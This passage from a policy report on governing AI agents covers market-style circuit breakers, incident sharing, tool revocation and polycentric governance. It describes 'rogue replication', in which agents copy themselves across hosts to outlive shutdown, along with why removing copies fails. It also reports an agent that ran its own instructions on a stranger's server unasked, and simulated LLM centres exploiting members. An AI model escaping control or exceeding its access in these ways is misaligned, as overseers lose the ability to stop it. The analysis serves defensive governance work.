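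The pause covered one exchange's contract, and many individual shares reached their worst prices after it. Automated traders had withdrawn from the stock market, and some shares sold for a cent while others sold for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 pm. A market-wide circuit breaker already existed, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which fell about 9%, and after 2:30 pm even a 10% fall would not have triggered it.

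Regulators responded by making all US exchanges halt trading together. From June 2010, if a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange paused trading in its shares for five minutes. Since 2013, exchanges have instead kept each share's price within a band around its recent average, and they pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Trading across the whole market now halts when the market falls 7%, 13% or 20%, and a 7% fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020.

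Badly chosen thresholds can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the halt, and on 7 January trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night, four days after it took effect.

CME could pause the E-Mini because every trade in it passed through its system and its members had accepted its rules. Agents that deal across the open web have no common system through which all their transactions pass. Reid and colleagues compare a deployer's hard limits on its own agent to the lowest level of the circuit breakers in financial markets, but the open web has no equivalent of the higher levels.

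### Incident reports between operators

The AI Incident Database is one public record of incidents, and its *Services Australia* page lists the Medicare case. But a database that relies on public reports could not have warned Services Australia in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the breach.

A better system would collect reports that developers and deployers have not made public. Australia's planned regulator could run one, but people may report more frankly to a body that cannot punish them. In American aviation that body is NASA, which does not regulate pilots. Since 1976 it has collected confidential safety reports and removed names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Companies would also need legal protection to share reports with competitors. A 2015 US law protected them from lawsuits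 and antitrust claims when they shared signs of cyber attacks, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in late 2025. It is less clear that such a law covers reports of misconduct by a company's own agent.

A false report does little harm compared with a false halt, but many false reports can make a real one easy to miss. If a developer's filters flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. The email to Services Australia sat for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked daily, so a serious incident would need a separate channel with someone to answer at night.

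### Withdrawing a tool or credential everywhere

Registries can delete a malicious tool, and issuers can revoke a credential, but each acts only on its own list. Suppose a malicious shipping tool appears in three registries. The first registry to discover it could publish a signed notice with the tool's fingerprint, and the other registries and the makers of agent software could block any package that matches. The CVE system already does part of this for software security by giving known flaws common reference numbers, but assigning a number does not remove the flawed software.

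The registries could run the exchange of notices jointly, or a neutral foundation could do it for them. A registry's terms of use usually let it remove a tool, but a publisher might sue if several registries blocked its product because of one mistaken notice. Registries would face less legal risk if publishers agreed in advance to temporary suspension with a quick appeal.

A false alarm can do a lot of harm. In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update that wrongly identified a Windows system file as a virus. Computers that removed the file restarted repeatedly, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations. A system that blocks a tool for every agent within minutes would spread a mistake just as fast. A seller might also try to use it to get a rival's tool withdrawn during a shortage.

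### Who could pause agents that belong to others

Several companies could each pause part of the agent population. A model provider can stop answering requests from agents that use its model, whoever operates them. A cloud company can suspend the machines that agents run on. For agents that shop, a card network may come closest to CME's position, because systems such as Mastercard's Agent Pay already mark purchases by agents. If agents' glove purchases suddenly rose twentyfold, the network could hold new ones for ten minutes while someone checked the report of a factory fire. But the hold wouldn't affect hospitals that pay by invoice, which could keep emptying the warehouses.

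Each of these companies can suspend customers under its own contracts. A joint halt is legally riskier, because an agreement among competitors to stop serving certain customers can violate competition law. A statute could define the emergency, name who may declare it and end the halt automatically unless a court or regulator extends it. Without such a statute, a company that pauses alone loses business and may achieve little, because some agents can switch to another provider's model.

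The harm from a mistaken halt depends on what the agents were doing. Five seconds without trading did investors little harm. Pausing a model could leave a hospital's order half complete, with the payment sent and no delivery booked. Deployers would therefore need a safe state for each task, such as finishing the current transaction and starting no new one, before anyone could halt their agents responsibly.

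### Mapping which agents influence which

A halt also needs a trigger. On an exchange, the price is enough, but a dangerous pattern among agents may not show up in any single number. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that specialised agents could together gain an ability that none has alone. For example, one agent might find flaws in websites, another write programs to exploit them and a third rent servers. The proposed remedy, as Reid and colleagues explain, is to map which agents influence which and look for places where capabilities concentrate in the network.

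Records of messages and payments would show the obvious links between agents, but influence through public signals is harder to find. One measure of it is transfer entropy, which is how much agent A's past actions improve a prediction of agent B's next action beyond what B's own past actions allow. This can mislead when both agents respond to the same event. If one hospital's agent reads about the factory fire a minute before another's and orders first, its order may appear to have caused the other's.

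Reid and colleagues find that open environments lack the infrastructure for such monitoring. Model providers and cloud companies could each map their own customers, and a public institute could combine the results. But if a random half of operators shared their logs, the institute would have both agents' records for only a quarter of the pairs of agents that dealt with each other. The logs would also reveal business relationships and personal data, so operators would need a legal basis for sharing them and strict limits on their use.

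Since 10,000 agents form almost 100 million directed pairs, a test that wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand would produce about 100,000 false links. An investigator can discard most of these by looking for groups and repeated patterns, but an automatic halt based on the raw map would often stop innocent operators' agents. The map is therefore better for deciding where people should look.

### Agents that copy themselves

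All of these measures work only if someone still controls the agent or a service it needs. An agent that copied itself to other machines and paid for its own computing power could keep running after its operator decided to switch it off. Reid and colleagues call this "rogue replication".

Models have become much better at the necessary skills. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that success on its simplified tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, although models were weaker at the later steps, such as keeping a copy running. Models have improved since, so these results probably understate their current abilities. The Medicare agent also took one relevant step without being asked when it ran its own instructions on a stranger's server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept its access afterwards.

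An agent's success rate on separate steps overstates its chance of completing them all. If an agent succeeded at each of five steps 60% of the time, it would complete the sequence in about 8% of attempts. But with 100 independent attempts, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts by copies of one model would not be independent, since the same obstacle might stop them all.

How hard an agent is to halt depends largely on where its model runs. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet can copy its instructions, memory and passwords, but each copy still has to call the provider, which can refuse to answer once it recognises the account. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a copy can include the model itself. Cloud companies and owners of hacked machines would then have to find the copies one by one.

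Partial cooperation among hosts may not be enough. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each make one new copy a day, and cooperating hosts then remove 40% of the total. On the first day the population doubles to 200 and then falls to 120, and after ten days it is about 620. The hosts would have to remove more than half of the copies each day to shrink the population, and the share they remove would fall if the surviving copies were mostly on hosts outside the scheme.

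In January 2021 authorities from eight countries stopped something similar by seizing the servers that controlled Emotet, malicious software on computers around the world. In April they used that control to uninstall it. Emotet was back by November, even though the authorities had legal power across borders and a central point to seize. Agents that ran independently would not need a control server, so investigators would have to cut off their computing power and payments instead. A false alarm could then shut down legitimate agents, because companies also copy their software to new machines when demand rises or a server fails.

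## An experiment on whether competing centres of authority restrain one another

Nobody on the open web has the authority to halt other people's agents. Polycentric governance relies on a milder sanction, which is that an authority that treats its members badly can lose them to a competitor.

The threat of leaving may restrain an authority less as the authority grows. Suppose several hospitals share the cost of a purchasing platform that one of them runs. In a shortage, the hospital in charge could divert some of another hospital's gloves to itself. If one of three hospitals leaves in protest, the other two pay noticeably more, but if one of thirty leaves, the hospital in charge will barely notice the difference. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this problem mathematically and tests the model on populations of language-model agents.

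### The model

Each group in the model has a centre, which makes the decisions, and members who have handed control to it. An agent can also stay alone. Agents can change groups only at the end of each period, which lasts several rounds. The table shows the values from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations alongside an invented hospital example, in which a round is a week and one unit is 1,000 dollars.

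| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Hospital version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | Size of a group, including its centre | Varies | Varies |
| *κ* | Cost of running a group for one round, whatever its size | 1 | $1,000 a week |
| *ℓ* | What a member loses each round by giving up control | 0.6 | $600 a week |
| *d* | What the centre takes each round from a member it exploits | 0.4 | $400 a week |
| *δ* | Chance that play continues after each round | 0.99 | 99% |
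| *L* | Rounds in a period | 5 | Five weeks |
| *α* | Chance that an exploited member notices and leaves when the period ends | 1 | 100% |

Everyone in a group, including the centre, bears an equal share of *κ*. The centre keeps control of its own affairs, so it does not lose *ℓ*.

### The smallest group worth joining

An agent on its own pays *κ* every round. A member of an honest group pays *κ*/*m* and loses *ℓ*, so joining is worthwhile if *κ*/*m* + *ℓ* ≤ *κ*, which rearranges to

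*m* ≥ *κ* / (*κ* − *ℓ*)

With the values in the table, the threshold is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has three agents. In a group of two, a member would bear 500 dollars in fees and 600 in lost control. That total of 1,100 dollars is more than the 1,000 it would pay alone. In a group of three, the total is about 933 dollars.

### The largest group in which leaving is a deterrent

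A centre that starts exploiting one member at the beginning of a period collects *d* in each round until the period ends. Later rounds count for slightly less because play might stop before then, so the expected gain is

*d* × (1 + *δ* + … + *δ*ᴸ⁻¹) = *d* × (1 − *δ*ᴸ) / (1 − *δ*)

If the member then leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). The model assumes that nobody takes the member's place, so the centre pays this extra amount in every later round. The expected loss is

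*α* × *δ*ᴸ × *κ* / (*m*(*m* − 1)) / (1 − *δ*)

Exploitation does not pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Both sides contain 1/(1 − *δ*), which cancels, and the condition becomes

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ / (*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ))

The right-hand side is about 48.5 with the values in the table, so the condition holds for a group of seven (7 × 6 = 42) but not for a group of eight (8 × 7 = 56). In the hospital version, the centre gains an expected 1,960 dollars from exploiting one member. That member's departure costs the centre about 2,260 dollars in a group of seven and 1,700 in a group of eight.

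Groups should therefore have three to seven agents. An experiment with thirty agents needs at least five centres, because four groups of seven hold only 28 agents, and can have at most ten, because each group needs at least three.

The range is sensitive to how reliably exploited members leave. If *α* is only 0.25, because members often fail to notice exploitation or stay despite it, the right-hand side drops to about 12.1. The largest safe group then has four agents, and thirty agents need at least eight centres. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Chávez and colleagues with Chilean fishers that fits this pattern. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed a single group of everyone, but without monitoring they formed many more, much smaller groups.

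The safe size of a group also depends on the length of a period. Groups of up to 16 would be safe if members could leave after every round, but the limit would be three if they had to stay for twenty rounds. No size would work if giving up control cost 900 dollars a week instead of 600, because a group would need ten agents to be worth joining, and a centre with that many would profit from exploiting one of them.

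The limit of seven means that in a larger group, the threat of one member leaving is too weak to keep the centre honest. A larger group can still survive, and its members may prefer it even if the centre exploits some of them. The model therefore does not predict that agents will keep their groups within the limit.

### Ten simulated populations

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents and 20 periods of five rounds. All the agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models in the study. Five simulations had a centralised start, with one random agent at the centre of a group containing everyone. The other five had a decentralised start, in which the agents began alone and could volunteer to lead. One volunteer became the first centre, and the others chose whether to join it.

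At the end of each period, the software removed every exploited member from its group. Centres then decided whether to continue, the remaining members decided whether to stay, and agents without a group could volunteer to lead, join an existing centre or stay alone. Agents could see each group's size, but not how a centre had treated anyone else.

The study calls a group viable if it has between three and seven members, and a period polycentric if at least two viable groups exist. By this measure, 117 of the 200 periods were polycentric, 55 after a centralised start and 62 after a decentralised one. All ten populations reached this state, but none settled there. Large groups attracted agents because the fee was lower. The centres then exploited their members, the members left, and new groups formed. One simulation stayed polycentric for ten periods in a row. Some groups grew to 14 agents,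 twice the maximum for a viable group.

The figure of 117 overstates how close the agents came to the model's solution. A period counts as polycentric if just two groups of three exist, even if the other 24 agents are alone or in one huge group, whereas the model's solution puts every agent in a viable group. Agents spent only 24.6% of their rounds in viable groups after a centralised start and 29.2% after a decentralised one.

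The rules also limited competition. Agents volunteered almost 97% of the times they could, but the software appointed only one new centre at the end of each period. A population that started with one centre therefore needed at least four periods to reach the five centres that the model requires. With free entry, exploited members might have found an alternative sooner.

### How the gains were divided

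Joining a group saves money overall, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each agent's payoff with what it would have earned alone. After a centralised start, centres took 104.4% of the total gain. The figure exceeds 100% because members as a whole did worse than they would have alone, which happened in four of the five simulations. After a decentralised start, centres took 91.9%, and members came out slightly ahead in all five.

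Exploitation explains only about half of this. Each member saves the cost of running a separate group (1,000 dollars in the hospital version) but gives up control worth 600 dollars, for a net gain of 400 dollars a week. Exploitation transfers the same amount from the member to the centre each week, so the share of members' rounds that involved exploitation equals the share of the total gain that it transferred. After the first period, that share was 52.9% with a centralised start and 42.2% with a decentralised one. The rest of the centres' take, roughly 50% of the total gain in both conditions, came from paying a smaller fee without giving up control. Honest centres of the same groups would also have kept that part.

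This also helps explain why nearly everyone volunteered. In an honest group of seven, the centre saves about 857 dollars a week compared with being alone, and an ordinary member saves about 257, so an agent has good reason to want to lead even if it never intends to exploit anyone.

### Why losing members did not restrain the centres

Exploited members always left, so the threat of exit was as strong as it could be in the model. The centres exploited members anyway because they could often replace them. Agents without a group could join, and former members could come back. Under a hidden rule, each departed member had a 50% chance of regaining the option to rejoin before each later choice of group. Some centres mentioned recovering members when explaining their decisions about whether to exploit.

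In the model's formulas, whether exploitation is profitable depends heavily on how long a departed member's place stays empty. In the hospital version, losing one member of a group of seven costs the centre about 24 dollars a week. If a newcomer fills the place after one five-week period, the expected loss is about 111 dollars, compared with a gain of 1,960 dollars from exploitation. Exploitation would become unprofitable only if the place stayed empty for about 200 weeks, twice the length of a simulation. In a group of three, where each departure costs the centre far more, 14 weeks would be enough.

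Newcomers also had little warning that a centre exploited its members. An agent could see that a group had shrunk, but members leave for many reasons, and those who had been exploited could not tell anyone why they left. A centre could therefore exploit one set of members and still recruit the next about as easily as an honest competitor could. The experiment did not include a working reputation system, which might have changed this.

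### Many centres and diverse behaviour

Even a population with the right number of centres can behave as if it had only one if they all make the same choices. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore distinguish structural polycentricity (how authority is spread across centres) from behavioural diversity (whether the centres act differently in similar situations). A hospital that leaves one exploitative platform gains nothing if every other platform would treat it the same way.

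The researchers gave GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the same situations that Luna's agents had faced, with the same histories and options. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the Sol model in that earlier series as the flagship and Luna as "fast and affordable". Sol volunteered to lead in 99.2% of cases and Luna in 96.5%, but they used the position differently. Over 1,988 decisions, Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 41.8% of cases and Luna in 31.8%. The published percentages imply the following counts.

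| | Luna began new exploitation | Luna did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sol began new exploitation | 391 | 440 |
| Sol did not | 241 | 916 |

The two models made the same choice in about 66% of cases. If they had chosen independently at these overall rates, they would have agreed in about 53%, so their decisions were related but far from identical. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since the same model can answer differently when asked twice. Asking Luna again in the same situations would have given a baseline for this variation.

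Sol exploited more often than Luna, but when Luna did exploit, it chose a larger share of the available members (82% against Sol's 74%). Almost all of the difference in frequency came from the decentralised simulations, where Sol exploited in 44.3% of cases and Luna in 28.1%. In the centralised simulations, the figures were 38.6% and 36.4%.

Neither Sol nor Luna followed the size limit closely. In groups of three to seven, where in theory exploitation should not pay if nobody replaces members who leave, Sol still exploited in 31.5% of cases and Luna in 20.8%. In larger groups, the rates rose to 44% and 28%. Luna's overall rate of 31.8% is higher than both of its rates here, so it must have exploited even more often in groups of two. This may be rational, because a member of a group of two is better off alone and the centre can expect it to leave anyway.

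The models also gave different reasons. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues identified four themes in the written explanations by statistically grouping words that tend to occur together. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, 67% of the weight in Luna's explanations was on the higher fees that would follow a departure, compared with 3% in Sol's. Sol's explanations mostly concerned turnover, including the possibility that others would fill the vacated places (65%, against 15% for Luna). Sol's reasoning was closer to how the simulation worked, but the explanations do not establish what caused the decisions.

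Other evidence suggests that centres running on different models could still be too similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models give similar responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this finding and argued that much of the similarity comes from the models answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they left open whether the wider effect is real. In any case, similar metaphors are weak evidence that models would make similar decisions to exploit. The comparison between Sol and Luna is more relevant, but it cannot show whether two centres that both run on Luna make the same mistakes at the same time.

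### Limits of the experiment

The ten simulations used only five random seeds, one for each matched pair. The 1,988 decisions are not independent, because each one depends on what happened earlier in the same population, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report the percentages as descriptions, without significance tests. Members did better after a decentralised start consistently across the pairs, but more pairs would strengthen this finding. Sol never ran a population of its own, so its higher rate of exploitation does not show what groups it would have formed.

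The prompt may have encouraged exploitation. It instructed every agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment", with no suggestion that it was wrong. This is a sensible way to test incentives, but it makes 31.8% a poor estimate of how often an agent would cheat the people who relied on it. Agents might have refused more often if the prompt had mentioned fairness or described the same act as taking money from members.

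The rule on returning matters most. The model assumes that nobody replaces a departed member, but the simulation lets other agents join and former members return, so it does not directly test the limit of seven. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had a good reason for the rule, because permanent bans in a fixed population of 30 would gradually leave agents with nowhere to go and break up groups for reasons unrelated to anyone's strategy. But all ten simulations used the same 50% chance, so they cannot show how much exploitation would have fallen if replacements had been slower. Running the same populations with chances of 0%, 10% and 90% would measure this effect.

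Leaving was also compulsory, free and certain. Real members have to notice the exploitation, find somewhere better and take on the expense and effort of moving, all of which lower *α*. Leaving still failed to restrain the centres, even though the simulation made it unusually reliable.

### What happened when journal editors left

Scientific journals offer some evidence about people who leave an organisation in protest. A publisher often owns a journal's name, but the journal's reputation depends on editors who can resign. In *Owning What Can Quit*, Cumming (2026) coded 57 mass resignations by editors between 2015 and 2026. In 19 of them, the owner had replaced or removed an editor, and no owner reversed that decision after the board resigned. The three reversals in the set all concerned individual papers.

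The threat to leave may still have an effect. Owners may give in to it before anyone resigns, and a list of resignations leaves out such cases. In 2018, for example, the *European Law Journal* withdrew an appointment after a collective protest, before its board had left. The list also depends on press coverage. Cumming has been in a dispute with the publisher Elsevier, although the coding uses public sources and covers all publishers.

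When a journal's editors resign, the journal keeps much of its reputation because ranking lists rate its title, not its editors. Any new journal the departing editors start has no rating. About 44% of the resignations led to a successor journal, launched or planned, and this was more common where a scholarly society supported the departing board. A society can promise in advance to back a new journal, which makes it safer for editors to leave together.

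The results of the delegation model would also change if every member left for good whenever the centre exploited any of them. The centre would then do best either to stay honest or to exploit everyone at once, and the same arithmetic gives a limit of *m* ≤ 48.5 instead of *m*(*m* − 1) ≤ 48.5. A single centre could then serve all 30 agents and still have a reason to stay honest. The need for at least five centres therefore depends on members leaving one at a time. To leave together, they would have to learn how the centre had treated the others, which the simulated agents could not do.

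### Choosing between registries and standards

Neither study looked at registries or standards for agents, so applying their results to them is inference. The centre would be whoever runs the registry, the members would be the deployers and sellers that use it, and exploitation might mean selling higher rankings or raising fees for users who cannot easily switch registries.

Replacing members who leave is probably easier on the open internet than in the simulation. A population of 30 can run out of agents willing to join a bad centre, but a growing registry gets new users who know nothing about its past. An operator growing as fast as ClawHub did in February 2026 could lose many dissatisfied users without shrinking. The threat of users leaving should restrain operators more once growth slows.

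How a registry earns its money could matter as much as its size. In the model, a centre values a member only because the member shares a fixed cost, so each member matters less as the group grows. A registry that charges each user loses the whole fee when one leaves, whatever the group's size. In the hospital version, a centre that earned 21 dollars a week from each member, and permanently lost that income when the member left, would have no reason to take the 400 dollars even in a very large group. A free registry that earns its money from advertisers or sellers loses less when a buyer leaves.

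Operators can also make it easier for deployers to leave a registry. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced a preview of its own registry in September 2025 and designed it for others to build on (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its documentation describes how other organisations can copy the registry's entries and run "subregistries" that agent software can query in the same format. If the main registry started to favour certain tools, a deployer could switch to a subregistry without rewriting its software. But copying the entries does not bring over the many deployers who keep the default registry.

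Sellers lose more by switching registries if they can't take their ratings with them. A glove seller with five years of good ratings on one registry would have none at another, much like the editors whose old journal kept its ranking when they left. Ratings on a public ledger such as ERC-8004 would remain readable wherever the seller went, although they are less useful because they are easy to fake.

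Leaving a standard is harder, because its main benefit is that others use it too. A hospital group that abandoned A2A alone would lose contact with the sellers that still relied on it, and the maintainers of A2A would hardly notice. Users would have to move together, and an organisation ready to receive them would help. Cumming gives the example of Terraform, software for managing computer infrastructure, whose owner adopted a more restrictive licence in 2023. Developers continued an open version called OpenTofu, and the Linux Foundation took it in. The owner kept the Terraform name, so the developers had to persuade users to follow them to the new one.

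## The case for and against polycentric governance of agents

In the simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, centres exploited members who were free to leave. People have often done better under similar arrangements, and the theory of polycentric governance comes from studying such cases. Around 1960, a large American metropolitan area typically had many cities, counties, special districts and state and federal agencies, but no single government for the whole area. Reformers called this chaos and wanted to merge the authorities into one, which was nicknamed "Gargantua". In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued that the overlap might be productive.

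They argued that independent centres form a system only if they take account of each other when they compete, make contracts with each other, or have somewhere central to settle their conflicts. Two American suburbs can take a dispute to the same state court, but two registries in different countries that disagree about whether a glove seller is a fraud have no obvious place to go.

Elinor Ostrom studied police departments in the 1970s to test the idea of polycentric governance. She and her colleagues found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments did the policing and only a few ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. Agents might benefit from a similar division, with many parties deciding whom to trust and a few issuing credentials, though this is only an analogy.

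Her later work covered fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, which many people use and anyone can overuse. In one laboratory experiment, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource, and economic theory predicted that selfish players would together put in 64. Players who could not talk to each other put in even more. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines reached 90% of the best possible earnings. The selfish prediction was roughly right only when players could not communicate and did not know each other's reputations. Agents on the open internet can communicate, but their reputations are unreliable.

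### Ostrom's conditions for success

Ostrom compared shared resources that people had managed for a long time with others that had failed, and listed the conditions the lasting ones had in common. A later review of more than 100 studies by other researchers found that about two thirds supported the list. The canal in the table is an invented example. The assessments of agents are inferences, because Ostrom studied people.

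| Condition | Farmers sharing a canal | Agents in open environments |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership and a clearly bounded resource | Everyone knows who may take water from which canal | Not met: anyone can create an identity, and nobody knows how many agents exist |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Those who get more water do more repairs | Partly met: deployers set their own limits, but volunteers maintain tools that many companies use |
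| A say in the rules for most people affected | Farmers vote at an annual meeting | Partly met: anyone can join an IETF discussion, but gatekeepers write their own policies |
| Monitoring by users or by people who answer to them | The farmers pay a guard | Mostly not met: operators can watch their own agents, but nobody can watch the population |
| Sanctions that start small and grow | A small fine, then a lost turn | Mostly not met: a peer usually accepts or refuses, and a cheat can return under a new name |
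| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | A village elder decides within days | Not met outside marketplaces and card networks |
| Government acceptance of the users' rules | The state leaves the canal to the farmers | Largely met in the US, where NIST supports industry-led standards |
| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Canal committees join a committee for the whole river | Barely met: no body coordinates registries across platforms |

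Several of the gaps exist because agents lack reliable identities. A penalty that grows with each offence requires a record tied to a name that the offender cannot abandon, and a vote on the rules requires a way to stop one party from voting repeatedly. On ERC-8004, researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as Sybils, depending on the network. An identity system would therefore help to meet three or four of the conditions.

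The incentives also differ from those on a canal. A farmer who takes too much water has to live beside the people who go without, and may run short too if the canal fails. A fraudulent glove seller damages buyers' trust in the registry, which is also a shared resource, but can leave before suffering any of the harm.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) used a different checklist, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every lasting society needs. Ruan looked for 64 social functions in the network of agents, tools and sites around OpenClaw and found at most 19% of them. The technical infrastructure was well developed, but active governance was almost absent. The percentage means little, because it depends on yes-or-no judgements from public documents, and some of Parsons's categories, such as kinship, fit agents poorly. The imbalance between infrastructure and governance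 is more informative, and Ruan found it again in payment, identity and communication systems that dozens of independent teams had built for agents.

### No authority can govern every agent

Supporters of polycentric governance can point out that no alternative exists at the scale of the internet. A seller's agent may run on a server in one country, use a model from another and sell to a hospital in a third. Two companies can adopt a common standard within weeks, while a treaty between the three governments might take years and would not cover other countries.

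Critics reply that many agents will never join. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms have no incentive to issue identities to agents they do not control, which leaves out many self-hosted agents.

Voluntary membership works against harms that require the victim's agent to accept a deal or a message, but much less well against harms that reach the victim anyway. The hospital group does not need every glove seller to meet its standard. If three reliable sellers do, its agent can ignore the rest, and a fraudster outside the system cannot take its money. But the agent cannot ignore a rush of orders from agents that never joined, because those orders raise the price the hospital group pays. Refusing to deal with an agent that is copying itself across hacked servers does not protect the group either.

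### Competing standards

Another argument for having many authorities is that nobody yet knows which rules work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes competing private bodies to oversee AI developers, partly so that society can discover new ways to govern. Registries for agents could compete similarly. One might require sellers to leave a deposit while another requires proof of payment with every review, and after a year buyers could compare the two registries' fraud rates.

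The drawback of this experimentation is fragmentation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that do not know which AI standards to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply, and cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. For agents, fragmentation also means fewer possible partners. If ten identity schemes are equally popular and each agent supports one, two randomly chosen agents can verify each other only 10% of the time. This rises to 38% if each agent supports two schemes, and 93% if each supports four. Supporting several schemes therefore makes the problem manageable, but each extra scheme adds software to maintain and another possible way in for an attacker.

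Companies can also agree on common rules. Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, reported in September 2026 that card and wallet companies, including Ant International, were working on shared "know-your-agent" rules. These would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business and set common certification requirements. Shared rules would reduce fragmentation but leave fewer rival approaches to compare.

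A more serious danger is that operators will choose the authority with the weakest requirements, which Faveri and colleagues call "regulatory venue shopping". A registry that charges sellers earns more by admitting more of them. Buyers can refuse credentials from lax registries, but only if they know which ones are lax. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities failed even though several agencies competed. Glove buyers would need published fraud figures from someone the registries do not pay.

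### Backups that fail together

When there are several authorities, one can fail without stopping everything. Suppose the hospital group can use any of three registries, and each is down one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will be down together one day in a million. But if half of each registry's failures are caused by outages at a cloud company that all three use, they will all be down together about one day in 200.

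The same few companies may also be involved in several supposedly independent centres. Axios' *Mastercard moves to set the rules for AI commerce* (2026) describes Mastercard's work with Google and Microsoft on standards for agents. Mastercard has also partnered with Cloudflare so that shops can recognise agents by their signatures. Cloudflare's list of recognised agents already worries critics of Web Bot Auth. An agent that lost its place with one gatekeeper could therefore have trouble with another. Defenders can reply that Visa, American Express and other network companies give people alternatives. That is an advantage over a monopoly, but the delegation experiment suggests that freedom to leave does not restrain a centre that can easily replace the members it loses.

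### Refusal as a sanction

A voluntary standard gains some force when enough participants refuse to deal with anyone who ignores it. Suppose a seller could get *N* orders a year, each worth *v* in profit, and a share *s* of buyers insist on the standard. If meeting it costs *c* a year and drives away no other buyers, the seller gains from joining when

*s* × *N* × *v* > *c*

A seller with 1,000 possible orders, a profit of 20 dollars on each and compliance costs of 3,000 dollars should join once more than 15% of buyers insist on the standard, even if the seller dislikes it. But a small firm with 100 possible orders could gain at most 2,000 dollars, less than the cost of compliance, so it would stay out even if every buyer insisted, and would then have no customers. Buyer pressure that makes large sellers comply would therefore shut out small ones, which a hospital may need in a shortage.

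Cheaper forms of identification would help. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that each agent register with a third-party registry and receive an identifier that works like a licence plate. The registry can trace the agent to a legally responsible person, but the identifier does not reveal the owner to everyone. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent may do and who approved it. If the basic level cost 50 dollars a year, the small seller would gain from joining once 2.5% of buyers asked for it. A hobbyist would still need a registry willing to accept an agent on a home computer, and a buyer could still insist on the expensive level.

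### Harm to people outside the arrangement

Suppose two hospital groups' agents buy most of the gloves in a region from sellers that meet every shared standard. A small clinic without an agent runs out and cancels operations. The clinic has no contract with the hospital groups or the sellers, and none of them broke a rule they had agreed to.

The hardest objection to answer without a government concerns third parties. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that private systems can manage legal relationships only between their own members or the parties to a transaction. Covering third parties requires public registration. Members of a private system could in principle set up a fund to compensate outsiders, but they would have to pay for it, while most of the benefit would go to people who could not threaten to leave. Existing negligence and competition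 law might help the clinic in some cases, if it could work out whose agents were responsible.

### How an agent pays by card

Card payments avoid several of these problems because a network operator sets the rules and can exclude those who break them. Mastercard licenses banks and other payment companies under its *Mastercard Rules* (Mastercard, 2026), and merchants join through those companies. Each network is a federated system, but the networks compete and none governs the others.

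Suppose a home carer tells an agent to buy gloves for no more than 60 dollars. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes how such a purchase works. Before the agent shops, Mastercard verifies it, registers it under a unique identifier and enables it to use "agentic tokens", credentials that protect the card details and can limit what the agent may buy. When the agent visits a shop, the company that delivers the shop's web pages checks the agent's Web Bot Auth signature. The agent then fills in the ordinary checkout form and enters a code derived from its token in the card fields, so the shop does not have to write new software.

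A shop that connects more closely to agents can also receive a record of what the carer asked for, including the basket's contents, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. The record can serve as evidence if the carer later complains.

Visa's version gives companies that run agents a single connection for registration, verification and tokens. Visa launched it in April 2026 and was still piloting it with a few partners when Worldpay's head of agentic commerce described it (Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*). Merchants accept the resulting payments through their existing Visa arrangements. American Express has gone further in protecting against losses by promising to back purchases that cardholders make through registered agents.

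### Who bears the loss

Federal law sets a minimum level of protection for American consumers. The table combines the legal analysis in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, with the limits in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| What goes wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the carer's card and uses it | She usually loses at most $50 | She loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, but can lose up to $500 if she reports it later |
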